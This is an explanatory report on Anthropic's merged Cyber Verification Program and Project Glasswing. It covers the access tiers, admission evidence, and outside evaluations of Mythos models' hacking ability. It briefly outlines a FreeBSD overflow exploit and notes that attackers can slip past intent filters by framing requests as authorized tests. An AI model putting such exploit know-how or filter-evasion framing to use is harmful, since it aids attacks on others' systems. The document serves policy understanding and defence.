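# Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Project Glasswing: the October 2026 expansion

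## What were Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program before October 2026?

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, merged Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), two programs that gave computer-security specialists more freedom with those models than ordinary customers have. The merged program kept the name CVP. It has three tiers of access, all of which include Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. Glasswing's members had found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a count released with the news.

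### Flaws, exploits and dual use

All large programs contain bugs. Most do little harm, but some are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to crash a machine, steal data or take the machine over. An exploit is the working code or method for doing this. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate jobs, and many vulnerabilities never get a working exploit.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs on servers. The code that shares files over a network copies part of an incoming message into a space in memory with 96 bytes of room, but it checks only that the part is shorter than 400 bytes. A part that is too long for the space overwrites data that controls what the machine does next. The instructions needed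 to exploit this ran to over 1,000 bytes and had to fit into 200, so a Claude model split them across six messages, the last of which added the attacker's key to the list of keys that open the administrator's account. The flaw is now listed in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-4747. Such an entry is called a "CVE", and its number lets vendors and customers be sure that they mean the same flaw.

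The same researchers also report a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. An attacker could use the bug to crash the program, but the researchers doubt that anyone could easily do more.

Companies also pay specialists to attack their systems. In a penetration test, the specialists break into a system with its owner's permission to find out how a criminal might do it. Red teaming is similar, but the testers imitate a particular adversary, often over weeks. Both kinds of tester write working exploits, as criminals do.

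This creates a difficulty for AI companies, because an attacker and a defender can make the same request. Suppose someone pastes in the source code of a login page and types, "Find a way past the password check and write a script that proves it works." The developer who wrote the page might send that message the day before launch, and so might a thief who copied the code from a public website. Carlini and colleagues gave their own model little more than "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". Knowledge or tools that serve both attackers and defenders are called "dual use", and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) applies the term to cybersecurity as a whole.

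For the general public, Anthropic uses a classifier, an automated filter that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as prohibited. Because the classifier works only from the text, when a developer and a thief write the same sentence, it has to block both or allow both unless something else in the conversation distinguishes them. Glasswing and the CVP were two ways to verify who was asking and whether they had a right to the system in question.

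### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

In March 2026 *Fortune* reported on company documents, including a draft blog post that Anthropic had made public by mistake. The draft described the model as far ahead of its rivals in cyber capabilities. Shares in several security companies fell by between 5% and 11% after the report (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its...*, 2026).

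The official announcement followed on 7 April. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The company usually gives the total as "roughly 50". It had no plan to sell the model to the public. Members were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. In the launch text, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

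Mythos Preview was good at finding flaws, but its skill at exploiting them worried Anthropic more. The researchers reran an earlier experiment with vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model one evening for a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), name the ability to develop exploits as one of the primary reasons for the restricted release. They were most concerned that the model could join several small exploits into a full attack. It did this nearly a dozen times on the Linux kernel, the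 core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, using two to four vulnerabilities each time.

The low cost also mattered. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, cost less than $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash a machine remotely, plus several dozen other findings. A skilled person might have found that flaw too, but nobody had in 27 years, and few people with the skill would have read the whole system line by line in case it contained one.

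Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until something breaks. Security people feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. In the short term, however, releasing the model was risky. When Anthropic announced it, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, and a general release would have let anyone use it to look for them. The company also lacked filters that it trusted to stop a model this strong. Glasswing was meant to give defenders time until those filters existed or until someone else released a comparable model without any.

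At first, outsiders had only Anthropic's word for all of this. The company could describe only a small fraction of its findings without helping attackers. For many of the rest, it published cryptographic fingerprints, which will let outsiders confirm later that it held the details in April. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans had not managed to exploit any of them because Linux has further layers of defence.

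### What the UK AI Security Institute measured in April 2026

The best outside check from that month comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that has tested AI models' cyber skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test.

In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI grades these tasks by difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete any at expert level. Mythos Preview completed expert-level tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each (a token is a word or part of one).

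Such tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network on which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

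Mythos Preview failed on another simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial plant. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts came on simulated networks that were easier to attack than most real ones. The networks had no active defenders and lacked much of the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it a foothold on the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access, but could not tell how the model would perform against well-defended ones. This conclusion is narrower than Anthropic's claims about reshaping cybersecurity, but it supports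 Anthropic's specific fear that the model could chain steps into a whole attack. Three in ten was also not an upper limit, because performance was still rising with the number of tokens when the budget ran out.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, and did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Shah in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without catastrophe. This is a fair point against the more dramatic coverage, but a weaker argument against the caution of early April, when Anthropic had to decide without knowing how such a launch would go.

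These figures are now historical, because Mythos Preview has had three successors. Mythos 5.1 scores 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that Anthropic uses, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### The first Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic wanted to test its new safeguards, which blocked requests that looked like prohibited or high-risk cyber work, on a model that could do less damage. The first model to carry them was Claude Opus 4.7, which Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, dates to 16 April. Opus and Sonnet are the company's general commercial lines, and anyone can buy access to them. Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, partly because Anthropic had experimented during training with holding back its cyber skills while its other skills improved.

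Those blocks were bound to affect legitimate professionals, so Anthropic launched the first CVP alongside the model. The help page for that original program, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, divided blocked work into two groups. "Prohibited use" covered work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or exfiltrating data in bulk, and it stayed blocked even for CVP members. "High risk dual use" covered work that can serve legitimate or criminal purposes, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building attack tools, and the CVP lifted these blocks for members.

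Joining was free, and Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days. Members had to let the company store their prompts and Claude's answers. Customers with zero data retention, under which Anthropic stores neither, had to set up a separate workspace with storage turned on. Customers who used Claude through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI could not join. Anthropic admitted that it would sometimes turn away people who qualified and would still block some of members' legitimate work.

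By the time of the merger, the program covered Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It still had a single level of access, so a hospital security team that wanted to analyze malware received the same permissions as a penetration-testing firm. The program did not include Mythos, which was available only to members of Glasswing, organizations Anthropic picked for the importance of their software.

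### The June expansion

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Glasswing, bringing the total to around 200. The new organizations came from more than 15 countries and from industries barely represented in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

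Anthropic also forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have models of this class and might release them without safeguards. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and open-source maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing could not grow to that size if Anthropic kept picking members in batches, and the company said it intended to scale up the CVP to offer capabilities like Mythos's. OpenAI already had its own trusted-access program, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

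In the same text, Anthropic wrote that it would need highly robust safeguards before a general release, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them. One week later, it said its safeguards were robust enough and put a Mythos-class model on general sale.

### Fable and Mythos

That model was Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. A Fable and a Mythos with the same number are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic (2026) calls them "two configurations" of one model in its system card, the technical and safety report that accompanies a release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes them the same way.

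Anyone can buy Fable 5. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed practically as well as Mythos 5. A novelist or an accountant would hardly be affected by the handovers, but a penetration tester would run into them within minutes.

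Glasswing members received Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, as an upgrade from Mythos Preview at less than half the price. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version that kept the cyber blocks but removed the biology and chemistry ones. A "Mythos" model therefore still has filters, but some are looser for a particular group of vetted users.

Later pairs follow the same pattern, and the two models' scores can be close. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the difference to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards.

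The June launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted three days. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

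### The promise of August

By late summer a security team outside Glasswing could use either Fable, with its strict filters, or the weaker models available through the CVP. On 21 August Anthropic added an indirect route to Mythos 5 when it began using the model to run Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Anthropic reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a user steer the model. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches cannot ask for an exploit.

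That suits a company that wants its own code checked, but it is of little use to a penetration tester, who needs to instruct the model and adjust those instructions as the test goes on. Anthropic promised such users that it would loosen the blocks on Opus and Sonnet in the following weeks and extend the CVP to Mythos-class models for defensive work such as confirming and ranking reported flaws. It would also keep expanding Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government, for those who protect critical infrastructure. In the August text, Anthropic still treated the two programs as separate. It merged them a little over six weeks later.

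## What does each of the three access tiers allow?

Members of the two old programs did not have to apply to the new one. In October Anthropic promised that they could keep using the models they already had, under the terms and security requirements they had accepted. Anthropic would move each organization into one of the three new tiers for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. A company could therefore be under the old rules for Opus 5 and the new rules for Opus 5.5 at the same time.

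Glasswing's members, about 200 organizations by June, went to Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks. In April, Anthropic had expected them to look for flaws in their own systems, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure laptops and other devices, and run penetration tests. The two lower tiers now allow nearly all of that work, so the placement was generous. Anthropic probably chose the top tier because members had been using Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted, and a lower tier would have taken permissions away from organizations it had already vetted.

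Anthropic said only that members of the old CVP would move to "the relevant new program tier". In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to the firm Fintable dated 2 September, Anthropic lifted its default blocks on basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work (finding flaws for rewards from software makers). Under the new program, penetration testing and red teaming require Red Team Access, while Anthropic sends individual bug bounty hunters to Defense Access. An old member placed in Defense Access could therefore have less freedom on Opus 5.5 than it had on Opus 5.

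### The same models with different blocks

According to Anthropic's current help page, all three tiers include the same models, and by December these were the three available at launch plus Mythos 5.2. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library and a team that tests power grids can both use Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic blocks more of the volunteer's requests. This is a change from Glasswing, where the main privilege was access to Mythos. The Mythos name may also matter less than it did in April, since Anthropic's October help page described Opus 5.5 as its most capable cyber model so far.

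Membership loosens only the cyber safeguards. A Specialized Access team that asks about dangerous biology meets the same filters as before.

The table shows the rules as of December. Pro, Max and Ultra are subscriptions for individuals, Team and Enterprise are for organizations, and the API lets developers connect their own software to Claude.

| Level | Permitted work | Intended users | Plans | Approved users |
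|---|---|---|---|---|
| No membership | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | Anyone | All, including Free | No approval needed |
| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Security teams and other staff who regularly do security work, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, individual researchers | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team, Enterprise, API | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person |
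| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, adversary emulation, development of exploits and offensive tools | Penetration-testing firms and in-house red teams | Enterprise, API | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Teams that test systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and interbank transfers | Enterprise, API | Up to 25 |

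Each tier includes the work of the tiers below it. Park translates the comparison table that Anthropic published with the announcement in *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. In that table, the work progresses from secure coding to defensive work, then offensive testing, then high-risk offensive testing, and each tier adds one step.

**Defense Access** is for people who protect systems. They monitor networks for attacks, respond to break-ins, write rules that trigger alerts, or take malware apart to see what it does. They also work out which reported flaws are real (validation) and which to fix first (triage). Critical infrastructure operators of any size can apply, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

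Individuals can apply only for this tier. Researchers on a Pro plan must buy usage credits to run Mythos. Those on Max and Ultra can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined, after which they must buy credits or switch to another model.

**Red Team Access** is for organizations whose security staff attack systems as their job. An organization can add only people from the team it named in its application. In the Claude Console, where API customers manage their accounts, every administrator takes one of the 75 seats. If the organization exceeds the limit, all of its Console workspaces lose access until it is back under. A consultancy with several hundred testers would have to choose which of them get seats.

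The plans that qualify for this tier have changed since the launch. In October, Park's translation of the table listed Team plans for both Red Team and Specialized Access. By December, Anthropic had restricted Team customers to Defense Access, probably because access on a Team plan applies to every user, so a company could not have limited it to its red team. Enterprise customers can assign a tier to particular roles, and API customers can assign it to particular workspaces.

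**Specialized Access** is for authorized attacks on systems whose failure could endanger many people or stop payments between banks. Todd's account of the announcement also lists telecom networks as an example. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant, and each applicant has to explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

Anthropic seems to have changed how it describes who this tier is for. The October table that Park translated listed kinds of organization, including systemically important banks and companies, allied governments and some security firms. On the December page, Anthropic describes a kind of work and says that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify anyone. It recommends Defense Access for most infrastructure operators. Under the December description, many of the Glasswing members who moved into Specialized Access might not qualify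 if they applied today.

An organization can hold more than one tier. Anthropic advises giving Specialized Access only to the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, Red Team Access to testers and offensive researchers, and Defense Access to the rest of the security team and to developers who do some security work. It advises against giving access to anyone else.

The program is also open to more cloud customers than the first CVP was. Customers of Google's cloud and Microsoft Foundry can join all three tiers, though they get Mythos about five business days after approval. On Amazon Bedrock, only customers exempt from Anthropic's data-retention rule can currently join. Coding tools and other third-party products that run on Claude can offer Defense and Red Team Access but not Specialized Access.

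### What stays prohibited

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a system offline), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious intent, though a careful criminal would avoid this rule by describing the job as an authorized test.

Anthropic presents these as examples, so the full list may be longer. It set out a more detailed list earlier, when it put Fable 5 back on sale after the June shutdown. That list divided cyber work into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The prohibited category included ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, as the current examples in effect do. It also included writing malware, evading antivirus software and setting up hidden channels for controlling a hacked machine. Red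 teams routinely do some of these things, and Anthropic conceded that defenders regularly use evasion techniques. It prohibited them anyway because it thought attackers would gain far more.

None of those three activities is among the December examples. Emulating a serious adversary would be hard without any of them, so Red Team Access probably permits at least some. Anthropic warns that its filters may block work that a member's tier allows.

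### What anyone can do without joining

In October Anthropic said that ordinary customers can use Claude for secure code review, threat modeling (thinking through how someone might attack a design), patching known flaws, finding vulnerabilities in their own source code, and sorting security alerts. But in its announcement of the merger, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". The table that Park translated allows ordinary users only secure coding.

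The categories for Fable 5 help explain the mismatch. Anthropic counted incident response and malware analysis as benign and did not mean to block either. But it set the filter to stop anything that did not look clearly safe, which catches some harmless requests, and it made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Malware analysis is allowed in principle, but in October Anthropic named it as work that the filters might interrupt. An analyst whose work is interrupted every day has a good reason to apply for Defense Access.

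Ordinary users can also search for only some vulnerabilities. Anthropic let Fable 5 look for those that other widely available models can find, since blocking these searches would hurt defenders and barely slow attackers. It tried to block searches for very complex vulnerabilities that normally take a top expert to find. This limit will move as rival models improve, and Anthropic noted that its classifiers might change.

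### One flaw, from suspicion to the power grid

Suppose an electricity company runs a web server where customers read their bills. One of its developers suspects that the server mishandles very long requests.

She can start with an ordinary account. She pastes in the company's own source code, asks Claude to review it, and gets an answer that points to a particular function. The filter may intervene if the flaw is unusually subtle, but Anthropic wants to allow work like reviewing one's own code.

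Next, the security team checks whether the flaw is real. They set up a copy of the server, ask Claude to write a request that should trigger the flaw, and watch what happens. This step, called validation, needs Defense Access. It might sometimes work from an ordinary account, but Anthropic names this kind of work as a reason to join.

Suppose the copy crashes and the team wants to know whether an attacker could also reach the customer records. To find out, they ask for an exploit that takes control of the machine, a request that requires Red Team Access. The company must have an in-house red team and an Enterprise or API account, and someone with authority over the server must approve the test in advance.

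The boundary between validating a flaw and developing an exploit is blurry. With the FreeBSD flaw, showing that an overlong message overran its space looks like validation, and building the six-message attack was plainly exploit development, but much of a tester's work falls in between. This may affect bug bounty hunters most, because some software makers want a working exploit before they believe a report, and individuals cannot apply for the tier that covers writing one.

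If the electricity company has no red team, it can hire a testing firm. Anthropic wants the firm to apply in that case, and the firm needs Red Team Access and a separate approval to work for customers.

Finally, the red team wants to attack the controller that opens and closes circuit breakers on the grid, which requires Specialized Access. The Fable 5 categories put tests of industrial controllers, telecom cores and payment systems in the same high-risk group as ordinary exploit development. The new program separates them, and Red Team Access covers only ordinary exploit development. Even though the company owns the grid, it has to show that its testers are authorized to attack such equipment and that Red Team Access is not enough.

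Even then, the ban on physical damage applies. The team could presumably use Claude to test whether a spare controller accepts a forged command, but not to cut power to a street. Once they know about the flaw in the billing server, the developer can go back to her ordinary account to fix it, because patching a known flaw doesn't require membership.

### Working for customers

By default, a tier covers only internal use, meaning security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. Anthropic also counts independent bug bounty research as internal use if the researcher is not working for a client. Work for customers is external use. An organization can apply for external use only after being accepted for internal use, and each service or product needs its own approval. Anthropic may expel a member that serves customers without that approval.

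This matters most to penetration-testing firms. Red Team Access by itself lets them attack only their own networks, but they are paid to test their clients' networks.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of external use according to how close the customer gets to the model:

- In a **managed service**, the firm's own staff use Claude on the customer's systems. The customer receives finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report or corrected code, and never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output.
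- With a **constrained product**, customers operate something that the firm has built on Claude, such as a scanner. They can start it, but cannot direct the model or read its raw output.
- An **unconstrained product** is anything else that customers use, for instance a chat window in which they can give the model their own instructions.

In October, Anthropic accepted applications for managed services. It was not yet reviewing constrained or unconstrained products, and companies could only register their interest in those. By December it was accepting applications for constrained products, but only for defensive work under Defense Access with data retention switched on. Unconstrained products remained closed to applicants. A company that sells automated penetration testing therefore still cannot get approval for a product that runs on Red Team Access, although its staff could do the same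 job by hand as a managed service.

Anthropic chose the order in which it opened these based on how dangerous it considers each one. In a managed service, a vetted employee reads everything before the customer does. In a constrained product, there may be no such review, but the customer has few ways to steer the model. With an unconstrained product, a firm could in effect resell its access to people Anthropic has never checked.

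### Claude Security and other indirect access

Anthropic sells a constrained product of its own, Claude Security, a scanning service that it moved to Mythos 5 in August. The service began its public beta with Enterprise customers. At that time, security vendors such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz were also building Opus 4.7 into their own platforms, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*.

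A company's administrator switches the service on, and a user picks a code repository to scan. For each flaw, the user gets its type from a standard list of software weaknesses, ratings for its severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested fix. To apply the fix, the user opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on whatever models the company can already use. A person has to approve every patch. The user can't type instructions to Mythos at any point.

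In August, Anthropic was also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. For instance, a tool for repairing flaws would run the model in the background and give users only a list of patches. Only chosen partners could do this at the time, but the constrained-product route that opened by December lets any organization with Defense Access propose something similar.

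Keeping users away from the model lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Anthropic acknowledged in its notes on Fable 5 that people can sometimes build an exploit from a vulnerability report or a patch. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but someone who had stolen another party's code would also want a list of its flaws. The thief would still have to write the exploit or find another model to do it, which is a real obstacle for the hardest flaws.

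Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) added two programs outside the tiers. OSS Scanner offers open-source projects regular free scans by the company's strongest models. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program gives engineering help, models and research on attackers to the people who defend the control systems of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

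## How does Anthropic decide whom to admit?

Anthropic takes applications through a website called the Verification Portal. An applicant signs in with an Anthropic account, picks the CVP from a list of programs, and applies as a business or an individual. The business category includes nonprofits, universities and government teams. Individuals can get only Defense Access.

An organization files one application for all its staff. Only an Owner of its Claude account or an Admin of its Console account can file it, so a head of security without either role has to ask someone who has one.

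### From application to decision

Anthropic first verifies identity. The person applying needs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. An organization also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider run a command in their cloud account to link it to the portal, which proves that they administer the account. Those who use a third-party coding tool start from an enrollment link from the tool's maker.

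The applicant then describes what the team does and how it will use Claude, confirms that it meets the tier's account-security rules, adds whatever evidence the tier requires, and accepts the terms. Applicants can't edit or cancel an application after submitting it. In October Anthropic placed each applicant in the highest tier that the information supported. By December applicants were choosing which tier to request. If they asked for a higher tier and qualified for a lower one, they got the lower one while Anthropic reviewed the rest of the request.

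It is easy to apply from the wrong account. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its Console account as separate organizations, and approval for one does not carry over to the other. The approval that Anthropic emailed to Fintable in September covered one organization ID, so any other account the firm used would have needed its own application. On Enterprise and Console accounts, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns the access to a role or workspace, so a tester who is still blocked after approval may be waiting for that step.

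Rejected applicants can keep using the ordinary models and any tier they did get. They can reapply after seven days, though Anthropic recommends this mainly to those whose situation has changed or who have stronger evidence. Reapplying works well for someone who forgot a certificate, but less well for someone who sent everything and thinks the reviewer misjudged it. Under the first CVP, Anthropic also offered an appeal form.

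Anthropic may also review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. In the September email, it tied Fintable's approval to the uses the firm had described and reserved the right to revoke it for anything else. A vague description might therefore hurt an applicant both when the application is reviewed and later, when someone has to judge whether a task was among the approved uses.

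### What Red Team Access requires as evidence

Applicants for Defense Access need only complete verification, describe their work and provide the security attestation. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants proof that the applicant attacks systems professionally, and the proof depends on the type of organization.

| Applicant | What it must supply |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of the organization's security program; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one proof of skill. Operators of critical infrastructure add their listing in a sector registry |
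| Established security or testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: authority to issue CVE numbers, full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a recent credit for finding a CVE, or a testing accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | A business registration at least one year old; public information about its testing services; at least two testers with offensive-security certifications; and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
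| Government red team | The team's name, leader and approximate size; the same confirmation about approving tests; and one proof of skill |

An in-house team can prove that its company has a security program by citing the cybersecurity section of the company's latest annual report, a current certificate or audit report under ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. An infrastructure operator can instead cite a security obligation that applies to its sector. Companies and governments can both prove their skill with certifications such as OSCP, public work such as research or conference talks, or a redacted report of an internal test.

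Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check without the applicant's help, for instance in a public registry or on the website of the body that issued a certificate. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence has to match the organization or person that Anthropic is verifying. Meeting every requirement in a row of the table does not guarantee approval.

The requirements are uneven. An established firm needs only one item, which can be a single recent CVE credit, and a two-person firm could earn that by finding one good bug. A firm without such a credit has to provide four items. This makes some sense, because a CVE credit is public and hard to fake, while a small firm's client reference is neither.

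All this evidence concerns an applicant's past. It can show that a firm exists, has the skills and has a reputation to lose, but a dishonest tester at an accredited firm would still pass the review. In-house and government teams confirm that they authorize each test, but Anthropic does not list the authorizations among the materials to send. Anthropic relies on monitoring to address misuse after admission.

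### How long reviews take

In October Anthropic replaced the first CVP's target of two business days with a single target of seven on its help page. This did not quite match its announcement, which gave a few days for Defense Access and a few weeks for Red Team Access, according to *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026).

By December, Anthropic had set review targets of two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access, and about one week for approval to serve customers. Specialized Access had no target. Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, but Anthropic did not say how much longer.

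Between October and December, Anthropic shortened its target review time for defenders but lengthened the one for penetration testers, and it was missing even the longer target. Seven business days was probably never realistic for Red Team Access, since somebody has to look up the accreditations and read the redacted reports. Anthropic can also meet either target by asking for more information instead of making a decision. It tells applicants whose reviews run late that they don't need to reapply or contact support.

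### A regional hospital applies for Defense Access

A regional hospital has four people who watch its network for attacks and clean up after them. They want to use Claude for two kinds of Defense Access work: taking apart malware that arrives by email and helping them work out which reported flaws affect the hospital's machines.

The hospital applies as a business. The account's Owner shows a photo ID and enters the hospital's registration details. The security team writes the description, and the hospital attests to its login rules, which get stricter on 15 December. The hospital does not need certificates, a public track record or proof that it counts as critical infrastructure. If all goes well, it hears back in two days.

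The most likely failures are clerical. The hospital may trade under one name but be legally registered as part of a larger health trust. It may apply from its Console account when its analysts use Claude Enterprise. One analyst may apply as an individual, and the other three will still hit blocks after Anthropic approves him.

A more serious problem would be the attestation, which a hospital can't truthfully make if its staff share passwords or log in without a second factor. The plan also matters, because on a Team plan a receptionist who drafts letters with Claude would get the same loosened safeguards as the analysts. An Enterprise account avoids this.

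The description should also cover only work that the tier allows. If the team writes that it wants to break into its own infusion pumps, it is describing penetration testing, which requires Red Team Access. A hospital with four defenders and no testing team would struggle to qualify for that.

### A three-person firm applies for Red Team Access

A firm with only three testers, who attack clients' networks under contract, may well use a Team plan or individual subscriptions. Neither qualifies for Red Team Access, so the firm's first step may be to open a Console account and set up billing.

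Next, the firm should check whether it has ever received credit for a CVE. If a recent credit names the firm, it can use the established-firm route. A credit that names only one of the three founders probably won't count, because the proof has to be in the firm's own name.

Without a credit or an accreditation, the firm has to meet all four requirements for smaller firms. A company registered eight months ago doesn't qualify yet and can only wait. A page on the firm's own website can serve as public information about its services. Two of the three testers need certifications, regardless of how skilled they are. The client document may also be a problem, because testing contracts are usually confidential and the firm may need a client's permission to send even a redacted version.

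The firm also has to attest to stricter controls than the hospital, including background checks and control over its own devices. Three friends working on their personal laptops would have to change how they work before they could truthfully attest to these controls.

A firm whose application succeeds still needs approval to work for clients. To offer a managed service, it must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It must also name a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and accept a separate partner agreement. In October Anthropic also required applicants to confirm six security commitments. A firm that sells two different kinds of test may have to submit two applications.

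The two approvals take about three weeks at the target pace, and they took longer in December. The firm might have Defense Access in the meantime, but Defense Access does not cover writing exploits.

### Grounds for refusal

Anthropic may reject an application even if it is complete. Its October help page listed several reasons an organization might not get access. The December version omits the list and focuses on what applicants should prepare, but Anthropic probably still applies those criteria.

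The first criterion is the nature of the work. Anthropic built the program for defence, and organizations that mainly do other work may not be eligible. A company that sells exploits to the highest bidder would presumably not qualify, even if its staff had excellent certifications. The second criterion is whether Anthropic can confirm who the organization is and what it does. This can exclude honest people who work under pseudonyms, as some security researchers do.

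Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal and regulatory environment, particularly the risks of diversion and compulsion. Diversion is an export-control term for a buyer passing goods or technology on to someone the seller would have refused. Compulsion is when a state orders a company to hand over its access or use it on the state's behalf. An applicant can't remove either risk by submitting better documents, because both depend largely on where the company is and who has power over it. Anthropic did not name any countries.

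Anthropic is "more cautious" towards organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, but does not ban them. Its concern is that such customers might repurpose what they receive. A single large police contract could provide most of a three-person firm's income and so put it in this group. Anthropic also invites government red teams to apply for Red Team Access. It is unclear whether the same caution applies to a defence ministry's own testers, who work for a military but may only be protecting its payroll system.

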